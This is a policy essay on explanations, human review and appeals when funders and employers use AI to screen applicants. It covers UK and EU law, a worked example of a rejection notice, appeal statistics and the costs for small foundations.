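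Funders could survey their own applicants without waiting for more research on hiring. A funder could ask the same few questions after the deadline and again after the results, and report the answers of successful and unsuccessful applicants separately. It should ask whether applicants think a person read their proposal, whether the decision took account of their circumstances and whether they understand why they were rejected, because a single question about "fairness" would mix these together. It would also need answers from a year before it introduced AI, or it might blame the software for complaints that its form rejections were already causing.

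## Explanations, human review on request and appeals

An applicant who thinks she was wrongly rejected can do little until she knows why she was rejected and that an AI system was involved. She then needs a chance to reply, a person to review her case, and a place or grant that is still available if that person agrees with her. A failure at any step makes the later ones useless. For example, a careful reviewer can't help someone who never learns that she may ask for a review. Timing matters too, since winning an appeal in July achieves little if the programme awarded its last fellowship in May.

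### The four safeguards in UK law

Article 22C of the UK GDPR applies to significant decisions that an organisation takes without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO's draft guidance describes what each safeguard involves.

The information given to a person has to be about their own case. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) notes that a privacy notice is not enough, however well it explains the use of AI. The ICO wants organisations to explain which factors contributed to the decision, whether they profiled the person, and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. To do this, they need a system that keeps an audit trail of the main decision points. An employer whose software returns only a number will have nothing specific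 to tell the candidate.

According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the ICO also expects recruiters to tell candidates when they use automation and how accurate the tool is, but accepts that too much detail could help candidates game the system. That risk is a good reason not to publish a list of keywords before the deadline, but a much weaker reason for refusing to tell a rejected candidate why she failed.

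Making representations means giving one's own side, including information the organisation missed. The organisation needs an address that somebody reads and must allow enough time for a reply. In a competition, an applicant who rewrites a weak proposal after the deadline gains an advantage over everyone else. A funder can consider evidence that it misread the original proposal without accepting improvements to it, but it should publish this rule in advance.

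Human intervention is a review by someone who can change the result. The ICO does not accept spot checks as a substitute, because the applicant must be able to start the review. It also expects organisations to monitor the results of these reviews, since frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system. The right to contest a decision requires a clear process, though not an elaborate one. Most people will probably make their case, ask for a review and contest the decision in the same email.

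The organisation has one month to act on the request, and can extend this by up to two months if the request is complex. A funder could therefore meet the legal deadline and still answer after its panel has spent the money.

In practice, A&O Shearman reports, the ICO found that employers do not consistently let candidates challenge automated decisions and that many do not clearly explain how they use automation. Employers who wrongly describe their tools as decision support may not realise that they owe candidates these safeguards.

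### Explanations in EU law

Article 22(3) of the EU's GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest a solely automated decision. When Britain still had the same rules, the ICO warned that these safeguards "cannot be token gestures". The safeguards apply when the organisation relies on a contract or explicit consent. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must provide its own safeguards.

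Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, which makes up for much of Article 22(3)'s silence on explanations. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this right means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached its result.

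The Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for them to understand which of their data the system used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets this standard. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see.

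A fellowship programme in the EU therefore couldn't just send a rejected applicant a table of model weights, or refuse to explain anything because its supplier considers the model confidential. British courts do not have to follow the ruling but may take it into account.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by some human decisions made with AI help a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision must rely on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A candidate could therefore ask for an explanation even if a recruiter had considered her AI score carefully before rejecting her.

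The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide one. AlgoSoc concludes that it is relevant only to people who can't get an explanation under the GDPR. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, but Article 86 does not give them a right to a review.

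Many tools have several parts, such as one model that summarises a CV and another that scores the summary. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat such a combination as one system when deciding whether it is high-risk. An employer that explained only the final score would probably leave out part of the system's role, since the summary may have omitted the candidate's best qualification.

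It is unclear when the Article 86 right to an explanation takes effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 but left the Act's general start date at 2 August 2026. Article 86 is not among the exceptions to that date in the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so formally the right already applies. But it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in a part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed. Employers can therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027, and candidates would be unwise to rely on it before then.

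Under the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), even after that date the Act will generally not apply to a high-risk system that was already in use unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

| | UK GDPR, Article 22C | EU GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | EU AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
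| Decisions covered | Solely automated and significant | Solely automated and significant | Significant and based on a high-risk Annex III system, even if a person decided |
| Explanation | The organisation must provide it | On request | On request |
| Representations | Yes | Yes, or as the authorising law provides | No |
| Human review | Yes | Yes, or as the authorising law provides | No |
| Right to contest | Yes | Yes, or as the authorising law provides | No |

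### Grant applicants without these rights

A charity or company whose bid fails has none of the rights in the table. A researcher who applies in her own name may have none either. If a person really considered her proposal, the decision was not solely automated. Research grants are also not on the Annex III list, which is why Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider the "la Caixa" screening tool to be outside the high-risk category. The foundation's applicants depend on its own rules, which in 2025 allowed no appeal.

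A public funder usually has wider duties under administrative law, such as giving reasons or following its published procedure. Technopolis Group argues that the AI Act does not settle how funders should use AI to evaluate proposals. The group wants applicants to be able to understand the AI's role in the analysis even if they can't see the model or the prompts. This is sound advice, but private foundations don't have to follow it.

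Funders that accept appeals often limit the grounds. The 2011 appeals policy of the US National Institutes of Health allowed applicants to appeal over bias, conflicts of interest, missing expertise among the reviewers, or factual errors, but not over differences of scientific opinion. A successful appeal led to a new review of the same application, not to a grant. An applicant who mainly objects that an AI system undervalued her idea might struggle to fit that objection under any of these grounds. A funder that uses AI could also allow appeals when the system overlooked or misread something in the proposal.

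### A useless notice and a useful one

Imagine that a marine biologist applies for a two-year fellowship and an AI system rejects her at screening. She receives this email:

> Thank you for your application. We received an exceptional number of strong proposals this year. Our fair and rigorous process combines advanced AI with human expertise. Unfortunately, we cannot offer you a fellowship.

The programme could send this to every unsuccessful applicant. It mentions AI, but the biologist can't tell whether a person read her proposal, what was wrong with it or whether she can reply. She has nothing to dispute except the tone. A useful notice might read:

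> We have rejected your application because our assessment found that you could not finish the project in 24 months. Page 4 describes 18 months of sampling that starts in month 9, so it would end in month 26. An AI system made this assessment, and no person read your application. It gave you 2 out of 6 for feasibility and at least 4 on our other four criteria. Applications need at least 4 on all five to reach the panel. If we have misread your plan, or you want a person to review the decision for any other reason, reply by 14 March. A reviewer who has not seen your scores will read the whole application and can send it to the panel, which meets on 20 April.

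Now she can see the mistake. According to page 6, a partner laboratory will do the first six months of sampling, from month 3 to month 8, so the work will end in month 20. She can point this out in two sentences, and a reviewer can check it in a minute. Even if she replies on the last day and the programme takes a full month to answer, the answer will come before the panel meets.

The useful notice would also help if the system were right. A biologist who really had planned 26 months of work would know what to change next year and would have less reason to appeal.

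### Reasons, descriptions and plausible text

The useful notice helps only if the timetable really caused the low score. The programme could have sent two other kinds of text that look like explanations but don't give a reason for the decision.

One kind of explanation describes the model, for example "Our system learned from 4,000 past applications and compares yours with them on five criteria." This may be accurate, and applicants should have access to it. But it is equally true of the winners, so it can't explain why the biologist lost.

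The other is a plausible explanation that a language model writes afterwards. Given her proposal and the word "rejected", a current model will write a fluent paragraph about her timetable, budget or publication record, whether or not any of these affected the score. If the system rejected her because her proposal didn't resemble earlier winners, the paragraph gives a respectable reason in place of the real one. It is better to have the scoring model write its reasons as it scores, but these aren't fully reliable either. MIT Solve's staff often found fault with their AI tool's reasons even when they agreed that an application should fail.

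A programme can test a stated reason by changing the relevant facts and running the system again. It could edit the biologist's proposal so that page 4 also mentions the partner's six months of sampling, change nothing else, and score the new version several times, since a language model's scores can vary. If feasibility rises to 4 or 5, the timetable probably mattered. If it stays at 2, the reason in her notice was wrong or incomplete. This is close to the Court's suggestion in the Austrian case that an organisation explain how different data would have changed the result.

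The test is harder to apply to models without criteria, such as those at "la Caixa". Carbonell Cortés and colleagues instead calculated how the result changed when they removed each section. In one example, a proposal did better without its section on ethical and social issues. This shows which section hurt the score, but the applicant still doesn't know whether that section was too short, badly argued or just unusual. The researchers regard the limited ability to explain results as the system's main weakness.

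When a person makes the final decision, the notice should give that person's reasons. A programme may use AI to turn a reviewer's notes into a polite letter, but the reviewer has to check that the AI hasn't added any criticism.

### What makes a second review real

The biologist's appeal will fail if the second reviewer glances at the score and agrees with it. Under the ICO's draft guidance, this reviewer should have the same training and authority as anyone involved in the original decision, have all the data the system used, and consider anything the applicant submits. These measures address part of the problem, but a good review needs a few more precautions.

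If a person took part in the original rejection, somebody else should do the review, because reversing a colleague's decision, though awkward, is easier than admitting one's own mistake. The new reviewer needs the whole application, because an AI summary that left out the partner laboratory would lead her to repeat the error. She must also be able to send the application to the panel without permission from the manager who bought the software.

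As with a first reading, the reviewer should record her own view before she sees the AI score or the earlier verdict. She can then look at both, make her final decision and reply to the points the applicant raised. If she nearly always changes from "advance" to "reject" after seeing the score, the review probably adds little.

A reviewer who cannot see the score still knows that every application in the appeals pile has already failed once. A programme can mix in some applications that passed screening, much as the "la Caixa" Foundation mixed in unflagged proposals. Even five among 20 appeals would mean the reviewer could not safely assume that every application deserved to fail, and would help to show whether the reviewer is unusually harsh.

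The outcome of a review also depends on the standard the reviewer applies. A reviewer who asks whether the rejection was unreasonable will uphold far more decisions than one who asks whether she would have advanced the application herself. The second question is fairer at screening, because a mistaken reversal gives the programme only one more full assessment to do.

### Who appeals and how often they win

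Appeal rates vary widely. In the mid-2010s, the US National Science Foundation declined nearly 40,000 proposals a year and received only 30 to 50 formal requests for reconsideration, or about one per thousand rejections, according to its reports on merit review. In the Portuguese energy-saving programme, more than a fifth of applicants appealed, even after the AI system was introduced. A householder can prove that an invoice is valid, but a scientist has no such proof of her idea's merit and will probably need the same agency's money again. Technopolis Group notes that there is still little evidence on the outcome of appeals where funders use AI.

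Health insurance has better data on the outcomes of appeals. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover older and disabled Americans. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that these insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered.

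Appeals therefore overturned nearly 10% of all refusals. Nobody knows how many of the refusals that went unappealed were wrong. If all of them were correct, the insurers should have reversed fewer than 10% of all refusals. If they were as weak as the appealed ones, the figure would be more than 80%. The true figure is probably in between, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. A reversal does not always mean that the original decision was careless, because some successful appeals included documents that the insurer hadn't seen before.

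Some groups are also more likely to appeal than others. In *The Assessment Gap* (2022), Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard studied property taxes, which American homeowners can appeal if they think their home has been overvalued. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, Black and Hispanic homeowners were less likely to appeal, less likely to win if they did, and usually got smaller reductions when they won. Tax appeals differ from fellowship appeals, but both depend on people noticing an error, knowing how to complain and believing that it is worth the trouble.

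#### Why few appeals do not show few errors

Suppose a programme's AI system rejects 600 applicants, 30 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly rejected applicants and 2% of the others appeal, the programme will receive about 14 appeals. A reviewer who made no mistakes would uphold three. The programme could then report that only 2.4% of rejected applicants appealed and that most of them lost, even though 27 of the 30 wrongful rejections would still stand.

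Suppose that half of the 30 work at universities with a research office that helps with appeals, and that 16% of that half appeal, compared with 4% of the other half. On average, four out of five corrections will go to the applicants with help. Both groups had the same number of errors before the appeals, but more errors will remain uncorrected in the group without help, even if the reviewer decides every appeal correctly.

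A right to review can't replace having a person check every rejection, because some applicants won't ask for a review. They may assume that the system was right, be too busy to reply or not want to seem difficult. Appeals are still worth having, because an applicant may spot a mistake that a hurried checker missed. But a programme needs an audit sample to work out how many mistakes it makes, because it can't tell from appeals alone.

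### The cost for small funders

For a small foundation, explaining rejections accurately and reviewing them on request may take up much of the time that automatic rejection saves. If a foundation receives 400 applications and rejects 360 at screening, reading those 360 takes a person 42 hours at seven minutes each. If an AI system rejects them instead, somebody still ought to check that each notice gives a true reason, which takes 18 hours at three minutes each. Reviews on request take another 13.5 hours if 5% of the rejected applicants ask for one and each review, including the reply, takes 45 minutes.

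| | Person reads every rejection | AI rejects, with 5% asking for review | AI rejects, with 20% asking for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the applications | 42 hours | 0 hours | 0 hours |
| Checking the notices | 0 hours | 18 hours | 18 hours |
| Reviews on request | 0 hours | 13.5 hours | 54 hours |
| Total | 42 hours | 31.5 hours | 72 hours |

The foundation saves 10.5 hours if few people ask for a review, but loses 30 hours if a fifth do. It also has to pay for software, staff training and perhaps legal advice, costs that a large research council can spread over thousands of applications. The human readers in this example write down their reasons as they read, so their notices need no separate check. If they give each application real consideration, Article 22C does not oblige the foundation to offer reviews, though it would be sensible to correct factual errors.

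A foundation that can't write detailed letters can still send one specific sentence that refers to a page of the application. It can accept short replies about factual mistakes for two weeks and schedule its panel late enough to consider any application it reinstates. Finding an independent reviewer is harder when the whole staff is three people who all worked on the original decisions. Two small foundations could review each other's appeals, as long as their applicants know about the arrangement and both foundations protect the files.
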